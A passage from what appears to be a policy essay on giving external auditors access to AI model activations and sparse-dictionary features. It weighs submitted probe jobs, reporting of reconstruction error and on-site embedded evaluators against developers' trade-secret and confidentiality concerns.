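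This estimate is based on concepts like chemical elements and cities, so it may not hold for abstract ones like harmful intent, where extra examples did not help Google DeepMind. Outsiders would also have to know which concept to request and trust the developer to use their text. This design would help most with rare, specific subjects such as laboratory steps, which a general dictionary is likely to leave out.

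**Submitted jobs** restore much more. This design is closest to Bucknall and Trager's category for running one's own calculations on a model's internals. An auditor could send code for a probe with a labelled set of harmful and harmless prompts, and the developer could return only the probe's score on each prompt. For the 8,910 prompts in Google DeepMind's experiment, the scores would be about 36 kilobytes. The auditor could use them to compare a probe on raw activations with one on features, which is the most direct test of what the dictionary loses about harmfulness.

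The developer would have to check outsiders' code, because it could be written to return the activations disguised as results. The developer would also need to limit which results it sends back. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, so sharing even the probe's weights would reveal the activation's length. New dictionaries could stay on the developer's machines, and outsiders would receive only the dictionaries' feature values, quality scores and similarity to the original dictionary.

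Such limits make open-ended exploration harder. A researcher who can look through activations may notice something unexpected and follow it up, whereas one who submits jobs has to request a particular result each time. The developer would also see every job and could learn what the auditor was looking for. An independent organisation running the jobs could reduce that problem, but it would need access to the model.

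Reporting the reconstruction error would be the easiest addition, since the developer can compute it whenever it computes the features. An auditor could then distinguish activations with identical feature values, such as (3, 1, 2), (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, −5), for which the features miss 29%, 0% and 71% of the squared length. The auditor would know to distrust the last reading in particular, but could not tell (3, 1, 2) from (3, 1, −2), since both have the same error.

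Measuring these errors could also help reveal whether a developer deliberately removed a feature. If the developer deletes the second feature, the error on (3, 1, 2) rises from 29% to 36%. With access to the errors, auditors of a closed model could compare them on crime descriptions and neutral text, as anyone can with Goodfire's open dictionary. But a difference would not prove that anyone had removed a feature. Even the GPT-2 dictionary that had a feature for "make sure" made larger errors on text where that feature was active.

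Working on site comes closest to having the activations outright. Researchers could train probes, look through individual activations, measure the dictionary's error directly and retrain the dictionary, while the data stayed on the developer's computers. If the developer also allowed steering, researchers could test whether a feature's label matches its effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar arrangement for other sensitive information, which part of the audit team would examine on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

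With embedded evaluators, only a few people under contract would see the developer's architecture, which seems a reasonable answer to the trade-secret objection. But the developer would have to include activations explicitly in the agreement and give researchers enough time and computing power to use them. Six days, the length of the Hugging Face inquiry, might be enough to train a few probes on prepared examples, but probably not to train several dictionaries and investigate how they differ.

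Other researchers could not repeat the evaluators' work unless the developer invited them too. A developer could partly solve this by keeping the model version, the activations and the analysis code, and letting a second team rerun the analysis later. Otherwise, outsiders who disagree with the evaluators' conclusions could examine only the published report, with whatever redactions the developer required.
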